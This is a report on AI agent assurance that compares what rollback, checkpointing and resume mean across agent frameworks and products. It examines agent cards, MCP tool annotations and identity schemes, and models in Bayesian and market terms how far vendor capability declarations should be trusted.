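# Declared and Demonstrated Capabilities in AI Agent Assurance

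## What "supports rollback" can mean, and who says so

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools. A tool is a function that the model can call, such as one that queries a database, makes a payment or sends an email. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) reserves the word "agent" for systems that carry out multi-step plans with observable side effects, which excludes single-turn chat. Developers usually build agents on an agent framework, a software library that runs the loop of model calls and tool calls and stores the run's state between calls. LangChain's LangGraph and Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK) are two examples.

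Vendors sell agents with short statements about what the agents can do, such as "supports rollback", "resumes without repeating work" or "read-only". A buyer often has little else to go on. How far the buyer can rely on such a statement depends on who makes it, what evidence supports it and what it means, which is less clear than it seems.

Take an agent that handles supplier invoices. It looks up an invoice in the company's accounts database and waits for a manager to approve it. Then it pays through the bank, marks the invoice as paid in the database, and emails the supplier to say the money is on its way. The agent's vendor advertises that it "supports checkpointing and rollback".

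### Stopping and continuing

The manager may take two days to answer, so rather than keep a process running, the framework saves the run's state in a checkpoint, from which the run can later continue, and stops. This pause is an interruption, and so is a crash, though a crash is unplanned. Continuing from the checkpoint is a resume. LangChain explains that in LangGraph, the developer calls a function named "interrupt" where the run should pause, and the framework saves the state under an identifier and waits indefinitely. When the manager answers, the developer's program passes the answer back with the same identifier.

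A LangGraph program consists of nodes, blocks of code that the framework runs as units. After an interrupt, the framework reruns the whole node from its first line instead of resuming where it stopped. For the invoice lookup, this adds one extra query. But if the developer put the payment in the same node as a second approval, for the wording of the email, the payment could go out again when someone approved the email. LangChain warns about this kind of mistake and tells developers to place side effects after the interrupt or make them idempotent, meaning that repeating them changes nothing further. It also advises rereading outside facts after a long pause, which is sensible here because a colleague may have paid the invoice by hand during the two days.

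Other frameworks have other rules. *Resume Means Resume* (Khan, 2026) compares what three framework makers state about work that a run completed before it stopped. According to CrewAI's documentation, restored runs continue "without re-running completed work". The makers of LlamaIndex Workflows tell developers to make the earlier work in a step safe to run again. LangGraph stores and reuses the results of completed "tasks", which are separate from nodes. Moving the invoice agent from CrewAI to LlamaIndex therefore changes the rule on repeated payments without producing an error message. Khan also ran the frameworks and found that some do not behave as documented.

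### Four things to roll back

Rollback means returning a system to an earlier state, and the advertisement leaves open which state. It could be the agent's saved state, or files or a database. It could be the agent's external effects, which are changes outside its own saved state, such as a payment or a message. Or it could be the version of the agent's prompts or model. (A database entry is strictly an external effect as well, but one that the company can usually restore from its own copy.)

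Suppose the invoice agent has finished its run and the manager then discovers the invoice was a duplicate. The table shows what each kind of rollback would reverse.

| Step | Restore the agent's saved state | Restore the database | Undo external effects | Return to earlier prompts or model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the invoice | The result disappears from the agent's context | Nothing to restore | Nothing to undo | No change to this run |
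| Manager approves | The run goes back to waiting | The approval disappears if the database holds it | The manager can withdraw it, but too late to stop the payment | No change to this run |
| Pay and mark as paid | The agent's record of paying disappears; the supplier keeps the money | The entry returns to "unpaid"; the supplier keeps the money | Compensation only: a refund | No change to this run |
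| Email the supplier | The agent's record of sending disappears; the supplier keeps the email | The supplier keeps the email | Compensation only: a correction | No change to this run |

For rollback, Google's framework offers very little beyond restoring saved state. In ADK's *Rewind sessions for agents*, the developer names a request to undo, and the framework undoes that request and all later ones in the session. It keeps the undone requests in a log but no longer sends them to the model. It does not restore data shared between sessions, and Google tells developers that they are responsible for restoring external systems.

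For the invoice agent, that kind of rollback can be worse than none. After a rewind to the moment before payment, the model's context shows an approved, unpaid invoice, and the obvious next step is to pay it. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents with persistent memory, lists this hazard as duplicate side effects. It also lists the revival of authority that has already been used up, which here would be the manager's single approval. The "paid" entry in the accounts database might still stop the agent if it checks. Restoring the database as well would remove that safeguard, so restoring more of the company's own state can leave it worse off if the payment itself isn't reversed.

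Some systems restore the agent's context and its environment together. *AgentRewind* (2026) describes one that returns both to the same checkpoint and adds a memory that carries information over from the abandoned attempt. Such a memory could in principle record that a payment had gone out.

Commercial products differ in what a rollback restores. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can restore their code, their conversation with the agent, or both. The code snapshots cover edits that the agent made with its file-editing tools. A rewind does not undo changes the agent made by running shell commands, or most edits by subagents, the helper agents it starts. Developers who build on the same software get a function that, according to the Claude Code documentation, restores files but leaves the conversation intact.

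On Replit, a platform where an agent builds and hosts applications, rolling back to a checkpoint returns the files, the development database and the agent's memory to their earlier state. It never changes the production database, which holds real customers' data. Replit has a separate restore for that database, with a default window of seven days. Replit was less careful in an earlier edition of its documentation, which opened with a promise that checkpoints capture "your complete project state", including connected databases. A note further down explained that rollbacks left the database alone unless the user ticked an option. Both statements can be true, because a checkpoint can capture data that a rollback doesn't restore, but someone who read only the opening would have expected a rollback to restore the database by default.

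If the company restores its live accounts database to the minute before the mistaken payment, it also loses every correct entry made since. Microsoft's *Compensating Transaction pattern*, a design guide for cloud software, gives this as a reason not to simply restore the original state when several programs write to the same data.

### Where only compensation is possible

The payment and the email lie beyond any copy the company holds. For these, the realistic option is compensation: a new action that offsets an earlier one that nobody can undo. Zhai and colleagues fit it into a classification of everything an agent can do, by what it takes to reverse the effect on the world:

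- **Idempotent** actions change nothing, so they need no undoing. Reading a file is one. (This is narrower than the usual sense of the word. Marking an invoice as paid twice is idempotent for most engineers, and it does change the database.)
- **Reversible** actions have an exact inverse: if $a^{-1}$ is the inverse of action $a$, then doing $a$ and then $a^{-1}$ leaves the world as it was. Creating a file and deleting it again is the standard case.
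- **Compensable** actions have no inverse, but some further action brings the world to an acceptable state.
- **Irreversible** actions have no compensation, or only one at a prohibitive cost.

The email is compensable, since the agent can send a correction, but the payment is harder to classify. Zhai and colleagues list a settled financial transaction as irreversible. Enterprise Integration Patterns, a reference site on connecting business software, uses a reversed bank transfer as an example of compensation, because the balance is restored even though both transfers stay on record. Both can be right, because getting the money back depends on other people. An honest supplier will refund a duplicate payment, but a fraudster won't. A vendor that promises to undo payments is promising something about the bank and the supplier, which it doesn't control, as well as about its own software.

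Microsoft notes that developers have to write compensation code for each application, that this code can itself fail halfway and need a retry, and that sometimes only a person can sort out the result. Compensation may also be only partial, as when an airline refunds part of a cancelled ticket. Microsoft advises identifying the irreversible steps and putting them after all the critical checks. The invoice agent's approval step is one such check, and it probably protects the company better than any rollback feature could.

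Zhai and colleagues go on to prove that once an agent has taken a compensable action that conflicts with what the user now wants, no algorithm can avoid the cost of compensating for it, and that a conflicting irreversible action makes it impossible to satisfy the user fully. The proof follows directly from the definitions, so it is not a discovery about agents. Its use is to locate the limit in the tools, where a better model or a better planner does not help. They also propose a measure that a buyer could calculate before the agent ever runs, the "reversibility ratio":

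$$\rho = \frac{\text{number of idempotent or reversible tools}}{\text{number of tools available}}$$

With three tools (lookup, payment, email), the invoice agent scores 1/3. The measure is crude because adding ten more lookup tools would raise the score to 11/13 without making the payment any easier to recover.

Research on agent memory and state has mostly overlooked rollback. Of the 435 works in the corpus behind *Always-On Agents*, only 27 expose any rollback mechanism.

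### Rolling back the agent itself

Teams that operate agents use "rollback" in yet another sense. Amazon Web Services' *AGENTOPS02-BP03 Implement agent behavior versioning and rollback capabilities* describes returning an agent's prompts, tool permissions and decision limits to a version the team has marked as known to be good, which may not be the previous version. If a bad prompt edit had caused the invoice agent to pay duplicates, this kind of rollback would prevent further duplicate payments but would not recover the money already paid.

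AWS recommends that teams complete such a rollback in under five minutes and rehearse it every quarter, because a procedure nobody has run may not work. AWS's *Testing, evaluation, and validation frameworks* warns that teams that first try their written procedure during an incident discover missing permissions, or prompts and tools whose versions no longer match. A team can therefore document, in good faith, a rollback capability it does not have.

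### Who vouches for it

The claim that the invoice agent supports rollback might come from the agent itself, its vendor, the company that buys it, or an outside body. Other industries have long had names for these roles, taken from conformity assessment, the practice of showing that a product, service or organisation meets stated requirements. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary standard ISO/IEC 17000, defines these terms.

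In a first-party assessment, the provider, here the vendor, assesses its own product. A second-party assessor has a user's interest in the product. This category includes the customer, and ISO/IEC also counts consumer groups, and regulators when they enforce consumer protection law. A third-party assessor is independent of the provider and has no user's interest in the product. Control determines the category, so a consultant who audits the agent on the vendor's behalf and under its control is still a first party.

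The agent has no place in this scheme, because ISO/IEC's parties are persons or organisations and software is neither. Yet agents can issue statements about themselves, for instance in an agent card, a machine-readable file that describes an agent's skills to other software. Tool annotations, which are labels such as "read-only" that a server attaches to a tool, work in a similar way. Somebody wrote or approved the card, so it can fairly be read as the supplier's statement. A chat reply is harder to classify. If a buyer asks the invoice agent whether it can reverse a payment, the model generates an answer that nobody at the vendor has reviewed. That answer is a first-party statement at best, and a careful vendor might well refuse to sign it.

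Vendors also don't always speak from their own knowledge. Google states in its ADK documentation that rewind does not affect external systems. A vendor that builds on ADK and advertises "rollback" has left out that limit, perhaps without noticing.

A first-party statement can still rest on testing. ISO/IEC 17050-1, *Conformity assessment* (2004), sets rules for a supplier's declaration of conformity, in which a supplier formally takes responsibility for a product meeting named requirements. The supplier must base the declaration on the results of an appropriate assessment, such as testing or inspection, which a first, second or third party may carry out. So "self-declared" can mean that an independent laboratory ran the tests and the supplier took responsibility for the result. ISO/IEC discourages calling this "self-certification" because it uses "certification" for a third party's statement.

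The declaration has to identify the issuer, the exact product and the requirements it meets, and include a date, a signature and any limits on its validity. ISO/IEC recommends that the person who reviews the results not be the person who signs. The supplier also needs a procedure for reviewing the declaration after any change that significantly affects the product's design. For an agent, that could include a new model or a rewritten prompt, which some vendors change often. One weakness in the rules is that the supplier largely decides for itself what kind of assessment is "appropriate". Even so, "supports checkpointing and rollback" falls far short of the rules, because it specifies no version or requirement and is unsigned.

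### Declaration, demonstration, verified claim

ISO/IEC's vocabulary defines a "declaration" as a first party's statement that conformity has been demonstrated. The agent market has nothing so strict, so this report uses the word more loosely. In this report, a **declaration** is a statement by an agent or its vendor that the agent has a property, offered without a test result. The formal, evidence-backed kind is called by its full name, supplier's declaration of conformity.

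A **demonstration** is an observed run in which the property appeared but could have failed to. Many sales demos do not qualify. If the vendor stops the invoice agent while it waits for approval, rewinds it and lets it continue, the audience sees checkpointing work but learns nothing about duplicate payments, because no money had moved. To demonstrate that resuming does not duplicate a payment, someone has to kill the process just after the bank accepts the payment, resume the run, and count the transfers. The count should come from an effect ledger, a record of external effects kept outside the system under test, since the agent's own log may be part of the failure.

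A **verified claim** is precise enough to be proved false, rests on evidence that its maker did not control, and applies to a stated version under stated conditions. This is a stricter standard than ISO/IEC's "verification", which requires objective evidence of truthfulness but does not require the evidence to come from an outside source. For the invoice agent, such a claim might read: "If the process stops at any point after approval, version 2.3 resumes and makes at most one transfer per invoice, provided that the bank rejects repeated payment references." A buyer can test this against the bank's records and can see that it does not cover refunds or version 2.4. The version number matters in practice, since Khan notes two faults in LangGraph's resume behaviour that users reported as new in the 1.1 releases and that were gone by 1.2.9.

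## What agent protocols and registries ask to be declared

A vendor that wants other software to find and use its invoice agent has to describe the agent in a machine-readable form, such as an agent card, tool annotation, identity token or registry profile. Each form's designers decided which properties a vendor can state, what anyone checks before the statement is published, and how far a reader should believe it. None of the schemes below has a dedicated field for rollback, and the debate over tool annotations suggests why.

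### Agent cards

The Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol is a standard way for one agent to hand work to another. Google released it in April 2025, and version 1.0 became final in March 2026. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) explains that the protocol treats the agent receiving the work as opaque. The client, the agent handing over the work, cannot see the other agent's tools, memory, model or plan. Before delegating anything, the client usually has no information about the other agent except its agent card, which that agent's provider publishes at a fixed path on its own domain.

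*We Have All the Cards* (Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales, 2026) counts 14 fields in the version 1.0 card. The provider must fill in eight: name, description, version, addresses for reaching the agent, default input formats, default output formats, capabilities and skills. Naming the organisation behind the agent is optional, and the card has no field for a date, whereas ISO/IEC requires both the organisation's name and a date in a supplier's declaration of conformity. The mandatory version number is a strength of the card, but it can be any string, and the format does not require providers to change it when they change the model or the prompt.

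The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* defines a capabilities field with three yes-or-no flags and a list of extensions. The flags all concern communication and cover streaming (sending results as they arise), push notifications (posting updates to an address the client supplies) and an extended card for clients that have logged in. Ghumare calls the capabilities "a promise, not a wish list", because an agent that does not declare push notifications must answer any request for them with a specific error. A client has little need to trust these flags, because it can easily test them, for example by opening a stream and seeing what arrives.

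Version 0.3 had a further flag, "stateTransitionHistory", for agents that keep a history of a task's states. The maintainers removed it as misleading, according to the A2A Protocol change notes, because the protocol had no operation for storing or retrieving such a history. Providers could therefore declare a capability that no client could use through the protocol. The flag was also the closest of A2A's core flags to checkpointing, though a run cannot continue from a list of past states. Google Cloud's Agent Registry still accepts cards in the old format, including those with the flag, according to the company's *JSON schemas*.

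An A2A task can wait in a state called "input required" or "authorization required" while the manager decides about the invoice. But the card has no field for whether a waiting task survives a server restart. In the second part of the guide, Ghumare points out that the default task store keeps tasks in memory, so a developer who wants them to survive has to switch to a database. Two invoice agents could therefore publish identical cards even though one loses every pending approval when its server restarts. A "canceled" task has stopped before completion, but its earlier actions aren't rolled back, so the bank may already have the payment.

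A vendor would most likely list "supports rollback" as a skill. Each skill needs an identifier, a name, a description and some tags, all free text. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* describes skills as "largely a descriptive concept" and as behaviours the agent is "likely to succeed at", but sets no threshold for "likely". Ghumare notes that A2A gives skills no formal meaning, so matching a task to an agent takes either a model call or the client's own routing table. Ghumare also compares the example prompts in a card to product copy. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues describe a process in which the client places this text in its model's context and decides, without human review, whether to use the agent. They find no binding guidance in A2A on judging whether a card is trustworthy, beyond checking that it follows the schema, which defines the card's fields and their types.

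A vendor could describe a capability more exactly by writing an extension. The card lists each extension under a unique identifier, and the vendor can mark it as required, in which case clients must understand and comply with it. A rollback extension could specify which state the agent restores and how a client requests a rollback. Listing the extension would still be only a declaration, but a reader could tell what would make it false.

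### What a signature on a card proves

Providers may sign their cards. The provider removes the signature field, puts the rest of the card into a standard order and spacing, and signs the result with a private key. The client puts the card it received into the same format and checks the signature with the matching public key. If someone altered the card on the way, the check fails. The *Card Signing* documentation for AG2, an agent framework, describes signing and checking as separate options that a developer has to turn on individually.

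Under the A2A specification, a signature also lets clients verify that the card comes from the claimed provider. This works only if the client knows which key belongs to that provider. The signature can include a web address for fetching the key, but an impostor could give an address for their own key. Ghumare therefore recommends verifying the signature first, then deciding separately whether to trust the organisation behind the key.

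Neither step tests the card's claims about the agent. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues stress that an authentic, correctly signed card can contain deceptive claims. A signature on the invoice agent's card would show that the vendor wrote "supports rollback", but not that the rollback works. The signature could still matter in a dispute, because the vendor could not easily blame a tampered file.

Providers publish cards on their own servers, so nobody has to check a card first. Google Cloud's registry checks uploaded cards against the published specification, which requires a version number but can be satisfied by a card that lists an invented skill. The registry indexes the skills for keyword search, so a vendor that lists "rollback" becomes easier to find for anyone searching for it. Google Cloud's *AgentCard* documents a trimmed card with only the name, description, addresses, version and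 skills. The trimmed card keeps the free text but omits the capability flags and the signature, which a client could have checked.

### Tool annotations

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects agents to tools. A server offers the tools, and a client, the application that runs the agent, calls them. Server authors can attach annotations to each tool. In March 2026, the maintainers described the four yes-or-no hints then in the specification on the MCP blog. The last column of this table applies these hints to the tool the invoice agent uses to pay the supplier.

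| Hint | Question | Answer if the author leaves it out | Payment tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only | Does the tool leave its environment unchanged? | No | No |
| Destructive | Does it make destructive changes, as opposed to additive ones? | Yes | Open to argument |
| Idempotent | Is it safe to call again with the same arguments? | No | Only if the bank rejects repeats |
| Open-world | Does it deal with outside parties? | Yes | Yes |

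The defaults are cautious. A client should assume that an unlabelled tool changes things, may destroy them, is unsafe to repeat and interacts with external systems. A tool author who changes a default can therefore only make a client less careful, for example by letting it skip a confirmation. This means a false label can remove a safeguard, while a missing one causes only some inconvenience. All of this depends on clients applying the defaults, and the maintainers acknowledge that clients vary in how strictly they do so and that many servers ship with no annotations.

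The destructive hint does not reliably show whether an action can be reversed, because the maintainers advise authors to mark additive operations as non-destructive. A payment adds a transfer and an email adds a message, so an honest author could mark both as non-destructive, although they are the two steps that the invoice agent cannot undo. Google Cloud's registry documentation describes the same hint as covering operations that "might cause permanent changes", and under that definition both tools are destructive. A client that skips its warning because of this hint is relying on whichever definition the tool's author used.

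The idempotent hint is closer to the promise of resuming without repeating work, but it covers only repeated calls with the same arguments. If the agent generates a new payment reference after resuming, the arguments differ, and the bank may accept a second payment even though the hint was correct.

### The dispute over untrusted hints

The MCP specification requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. The designers disagreed about how clients should use untrusted annotations. During the original review, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, said the information would be very useful if clients could trust it, but wondered how a client could use a flag it knew to be untrustworthy. Basil Hosmer argued that clients should ignore all annotations from untrusted servers, even a tool's display title. They settled on calling every annotation a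 hint, which clients should distrust by default but can give as much weight as they choose.

For the four behavioural hints, Hosmer's position is hard to fault if the client applies the defaults. The client already treats tools as destructive, so an untrusted server's "destructive" label adds no information, and its "read-only" label isn't safe to rely on. Untrusted hints help only a client that is laxer than the specification, because a warning may trigger a confirmation that the client would otherwise have skipped. Hosmer was probably too strict about titles, since the maintainers note that the worst outcome there is a bad display name.

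The compromise depends heavily on what counts as "trusted". According to the maintainers, most clients treat installing a server as trusting it, so a user who installs one for a single tool also ends up trusting the labels on all its other tools. Trusting the author is also better protection against lies than against mistakes. The invoice agent's vendor might honestly label the lookup tool read-only, then change it a month later so that it marks each invoice as viewed, and forget to update the label.

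### Hint or contract

By March 2026, contributors had filed five proposals for new annotations or related features, on subjects such as secrets, unsafe output and trust. None of the titles mentions rollback or reversibility. The maintainers suggest sorting such proposals by whether the label is a hint or a contract. A hint informs a decision and stays useful even if some servers get it wrong. They consider a label a contract if it is useful only when true, and would move it to a layer that can enforce it, such as the one that controls permissions or the one that runs the tool.

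The existing read-only hint already makes this distinction hard to maintain, because a client that skips a confirmation relies on the label being true. A "reversible" hint would make it harder, since its main use would be to let an agent act first and undo the action if something went wrong. If the label were false, the company would find out when the undo failed, after skipping the check that could have prevented the damage. By the maintainers' own test, then, reversibility belongs in a contract.

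Enforcing such a contract is difficult. A company can enforce "read-only" by giving the lookup tool a database account without write permission, but no setting makes a payment reversible when the outcome depends on the bank and the supplier. Reversibility also depends on what other tools are available, since a refund tool in the same session changes what the agent can do about a mistaken payment. The maintainers similarly consider risk a property of the session rather than of any single tool. This may help explain why the hint is missing, though they don't give it as their reason.

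### Identity and registry proposals

Several proposals try to attach stronger evidence to an agent's description. In *Beyond DNS*, Raskar, Chari and colleagues (2025) propose AgentFacts, a signed document that a shared index of agents points to. They want to move from self-advertising to audited metadata, and observe that an ordinary web certificate proves who owns a domain but not how an agent behaves. AgentFacts documents use verifiable credentials, which are signed statements that software can check and the issuer can revoke. In the minimal schema, the certification field covers both agents certified through an index and agents certified by their providers. The capabilities field holds declared capabilities and performance on them, and outside auditing is optional. The proposal also requires an authorised issuer to sign every document, and it is not obvious how self-certification fits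 with that rule.

A credential shows only that its issuer made the statement in it, so Raskar and colleagues overstate their case when they write that signed documents and credential checks ensure that agents "cannot falsify capabilities". If the issuer also sells the agent, the client has only the vendor's signed declaration. A credential from an outside auditor is worth more or less depending on what the auditor did, and the proposal lets each group of issuers set its own policies. More promisingly, clients can set their own terms, such as accepting only listed issuers or demanding at least two independent audits. An issuer could also revoke a credential attesting to rollback after the vendor changed the agent.

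*OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (Nagabhushanaradhya, 2025) extends OpenID Connect, a standard that many websites use for logins. It adds the agent's model, its provider and the party it acts for to the identity token that the agent presents to a service. A recommended capabilities field lists short identifiers. Developers should take these from an established taxonomy where one exists and may otherwise invent their own. The invoice agent's vendor could then enter "acme:rollback" and decide for itself what that means.

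The same token can carry an attestation, which is cryptographic evidence about the software's integrity and origin. The receiving service checks the signature and timestamp, and compares measurements of the platform with known good values. These checks can show that the expected software is running, but not that its rollback works. If someone has tested version 2.3 of the invoice agent, an attestation could support part of a verified claim by helping to establish that the buyer is now dealing with that version, to the extent that the measurements cover it.

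### Claims, not contracts

*Agent Capability and Profile Model (ACPM)* (van Bussel, 2026) has the most detailed vocabulary for capabilities. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), dated June 2026, and it lapses on 27 December unless someone renews or replaces it. For each capability, the vendor gives one of four support levels: native, emulated, partial or none. With "partial", the vendor should explain the limits in a note. "None" lets a reader distinguish a feature that the agent lacks from one that nobody has assessed. The draft does not name rollback, but it allows new entries under headings such as "state", so a vendor could declare "state.rollback" as native and add a note about payments.

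One of the draft's design principles is "Claims, not contracts", so everything in an ACPM profile is a hint in the MCP maintainers' sense. Van Bussel writes that readers must treat every field as self-reported unless they verify it themselves, and should probe the agent before relying on a "native" claim for a safety-relevant feature. The other schemes here don't include such a direct instruction to test a capability.

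The format's labels are looser than its instructions. The five trust levels run from "untrusted" to "enterprise", and the middle one, "verified", covers claims that somebody checked "even if only by self-certification", which is far below the standard set earlier for a verified claim. ACPM also has conformance levels, which vendors certify for themselves. To reach the "Trusted" level, a vendor needs a valid file, at least one capability entry and a trust level of "verified" or above. A vendor can meet these requirements without anyone else examining the agent. The highest conformance level requires a signature, but nobody has to check it. A program that filters for "Trusted" agents would apply none of van Bussel's warnings unless its developer had built them in.

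The draft also mixes declarations with observations. A vendor may enter an uptime figure that it has promised by contract or one that it has measured, and the format does not record which. Van Bussel lists this as a known limitation.

### A rule against overstating replay

*Beyond Object Validation* (Liu, 2026) proposes SIP-RC, a profile that treats an overstated declaration as an error. It applies to packages of files that agents produce, such as a report with its evidence and certificate. Liu developed it after a release in which the report listed 100 points, although the underlying record supported only 60 points and a failed certificate. Every automated check had passed because each file was valid on its own.

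SIP-RC separates two properties of the run behind a file. Risk covers whether the run reached outside systems and what it could write. Assurance covers how well someone can replay the result, with three levels: none, trace only, and deterministic replay, which reproduces the run exactly. If file $d$ derives from file $u$, the profile requires

$$\mathrm{risk}(u) \preceq \mathrm{risk}(d), \qquad \mathrm{assurance}(d) \preceq \mathrm{assurance}(u)$$

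Claiming deterministic replay triggers an error if the report's evidence has only a trace. A developer can raise the replay level through an explicit, recorded step, such as adding saved inputs that make the replay deterministic.

Liu has not yet tested the full profile against simpler checks, and the profile can catch only faults that its users have modelled and whose files they have listed. Replay is also different from rollback. A perfect replay of the invoice run would reproduce the decision to pay but would not return the money. Liu separates the two by ruling that better replayability cannot erase an external call or write that has already happened.

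### Where the promise of rollback goes

None of these schemes defines a rollback field, so a vendor has to declare rollback in a free-text skill, an extension, an identifier of its own, its documentation or its answers to a buyer's questionnaire. Adding a yes-or-no field would not help much, because the value could be "yes" for both Replit and Google's ADK even though their rollbacks restore different things.

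None of the schemes gives credit specifically for declaring rollback. ACPM comes closest, because any single capability entry, including one for rollback, raises a profile from "Basic" to "Tooled". As written, the rule would count even an entry with the support level "none". The bigger reward is probably commercial, since a vendor that mentions rollback in its agent card can appear in more searches and may win work from clients that choose agents by their listed skills.

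| Scheme | Who declares | Check before publication | Instruction to the reader | Place for rollback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2A agent card | Provider | None required; Google Cloud's registry checks the format | Verify a signature before trusting the card | Skill text or an extension |
| MCP tool annotations | Server author | None required; Google Cloud's registry checks the format | Distrust unless the server is trusted | None; "destructive" is the nearest hint |
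| AgentFacts | Provider or outside issuer | Issuer's signature; audit optional | Check the credentials and choose which issuers to accept | None in the minimal schema |
| OpenID Connect for Agents | Provider, in a token from a login server | Login server authenticates the agent; attestation recommended | Validate the token and any attestation | Vendor's own identifier |
| ACPM | Whoever publishes the profile | Format only; vendors certify their own conformance | Treat every field as a claim and probe safety-relevant ones | Vendor's own "state" entry |
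| SIP-RC | Producer of the release | Validator separate from the generator | Accept only releases that pass | None; replayability is the nearest field |

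## What a declaration can establish by itself

A client that searches agent cards for the word "rollback" is checking text that the vendor wrote. *Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) calls this kind of check self-attested. The paper is about harnesses, the software that runs an agent's loop and decides when a task is finished, but its definition also fits agent cards.

### Checks that the subject can answer

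Let $s$ be the subject of a check. The check extracts a value $f(s)$, which should reflect some property of $s$, and tests whether that value meets a criterion $Q$. The check is self-attested if $s$ can determine the value whether or not $s$ has the property. In the card search, $s$ is the invoice agent together with its vendor, $f(s)$ is the text of the card, and $Q$ is that the text contains "rollback".

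Such a check can pass a subject that lacks the property. Some value must satisfy $Q$, or no subject would pass. A subject $s^*$ without the property controls $f(s^*)$, so it can set $f(s^*)$ to a value that satisfies $Q$ and pass the check.

It is hard to notice when the thing being checked controls the value that the check relies on. Bhardwaj and colleagues' own harness required a written reason for every "pass" verdict. To detect blank reasons, it called the text object's "strip" function, which removes surrounding spaces, and checked whether anything remained. But a programmer can define a new type of text with its own version of that function. When an empty reason of such a type was stripped, it returned "looks-fine", so the verdict passed without an explanation. The test for this rule called the same function on the same object, so it passed too.

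Test equipment can have the same flaw. The developers had tested their installer against a simulated user system that accepted every installation, although many real systems refuse installations of that kind. Similarly, testing a rollback against a simulated bank that accepts every refund would not show whether a real bank would accept one.

The remedy is to read a value that the subject does not control. To check for blank reasons, Bhardwaj and colleagues switched to Python's built-in "strip", which the text object cannot replace. For the invoice agent, an effect ledger supplies that value. A tester must also check that a payment was made, since an agent that never pays anyone also makes no duplicate payments. Bhardwaj and colleagues treat the lack of such a check as a separate defect, and found it in a bookkeeping check that accepted an empty ledger because zero debits equal zero credits.

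The proof shows that a false pass is possible, but not that it is common. Bhardwaj and colleagues report three self-attested checks, from parts of their software that share no code. They conclude that the defect exists and recurs, but do not claim a rate at which it occurs. A vendor that could lie about rollback may have good reasons not to, so a declaration can still be weak evidence.

### How far a declaration should move a buyer

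The following numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose that 60% of products have working rollback and all of them declare it, while half of the rest declare it as well. Write $W$ for "rollback works" and $D$ for "the vendor declares it". By Bayes' rule:

$$P(W \mid D) = \frac{0.6 \times 1}{0.6 \times 1 + 0.4 \times 0.5} = \frac{0.6}{0.8} = 0.75$$

The declaration raises the probability from 60% to 75%. Now suppose the buyer runs a test that 95% of working products and 10% of broken ones pass. Starting from 75%:

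$$P(W \mid D, \text{pass}) = \frac{0.75 \times 0.95}{0.75 \times 0.95 + 0.25 \times 0.10} = \frac{0.7125}{0.7375} \approx 0.97$$

The same calculation for 1,000 products looks like this:

| Products | Rollback works | Rollback does not work | Share that work |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 600 | 400 | 60% |
| Declare rollback | 600 | 200 | 75% |
| Declare rollback and pass the test | 570 | 20 | 97% |

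A working product is twice as likely as a broken one to carry the declaration, but 9.5 times as likely to pass the test. If the buyer ignored declarations and tested all 1,000 products, 570 working and 40 broken ones would pass, so 93% of those that passed would work. When the buyer has a good test, requiring the declaration as well raises that share by only about three percentage points. A missing declaration is more informative in this example, because none of the 200 products without one has working rollback. It would be less informative in practice, because some vendors leave working features off their cards.

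The 97% figure holds only if the test result depends solely on whether rollback works. Suppose the vendors that declare falsely have tuned their products to a published test, so that half of those products pass. Then 570 working and 100 broken products pass, and the figure drops to 85%. If the test reads a log that these vendors control, all 200 broken products could pass. The figure would then fall to 74%, slightly lower than before the test.

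The 10% false-pass rate is also easy to underestimate. Bhardwaj and colleagues tested their repaired checks on deliberately damaged work and found no false passes in 209 cases, but they had used the same damaged work to guide the repairs. When they damaged the work in new ways without changing the checks, the false-pass rate was 23.3%. At that rate, a pass in the example would raise the buyer's confidence to 92%.

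For the declaration itself, everything turns on the assumption that only half of the vendors without working rollback claim to have it.

### What makes a false declaration costly

Mittal (2026), in *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons*, argues that if declarations are free and nobody verifies them, that share won't stay at half. The title refers to George Akerlof's 1970 account of how hidden quality can drive good sellers out of a market. If clients trusted one message more than another, any provider sending the less trusted message could gain by switching, and switching is free. The outcome is stable only when clients trust every message equally. In the example, all 400 vendors without working rollback would declare it, and a declaration would leave the buyer's confidence at 60%. Vendors would also stop paying to make rollback work, because it would earn them nothing extra.

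Mittal's model assumes that vendors lie whenever they gain from it, which is unfair to many of them, but it also shows when honesty is in a vendor's interest. Let $g$ be the gain from passing as reliable and $c$ the loss from making a false claim. If a true claim carries no extra loss, then when $c > g$, only vendors whose claims are true gain by making them. Legal liability, warranties, reputation and repeated dealing can all contribute to $c$.

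**Liability.** In April 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) announced a settlement with Workado, which had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. According to the complaint, independent testing on general-purpose content found 53% accuracy. The FTC alleged that the claim was false, misleading or unsubstantiated when Workado made it (Federal Register, 2025). The FTC says the final order bars Workado from making claims about how well its detectors work unless the claims are not misleading and it already has competent and reliable evidence for them. A duty to hold evidence also helps prevent honest mistakes. A vendor that built on Google's ADK without checking what rewind restores would have to check before advertising rollback.

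*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) gives the most optimistic theory of declarations. Suppose a seller guarantees its statements and buyers can check them at no cost after the sale. If the seller says that a box holds "at least six apples", buyers should infer exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven. They treat a statement without a guarantee as if the seller had said nothing. Because buyers assume the worst quality consistent with what the seller guarantees, the seller does best by disclosing everything. This holds even for a monopolist that will never deal with the buyer again.

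Rollback satisfies these conditions only partly, since checking it takes a deliberate test or a real failure. Grossman's second argument covers qualities that are hard to check, such as how well a car was built. The seller can instead guarantee against a breakdown, which is easy to observe. A vendor could likewise promise to reimburse any duplicate payment made after the agent resumes. But Grossman assumes that the chance of a breakdown depends only on the product's quality. Duplicate payments also depend on the bank and on how the buyer configured the agent, so a cautious vendor would add exclusions.

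**Reputation and repeated dealing.** Rasmusen (1989), in *Product Quality with Information Dissemination and Switching Costs*, summarises a well-known model by Klein and Leffler, in which prices stay above the cost of production and sellers maintain quality to protect those future profits. Mittal puts the future loss from a false claim at roughly

$$\frac{\delta}{1-\delta}\,p\,g$$

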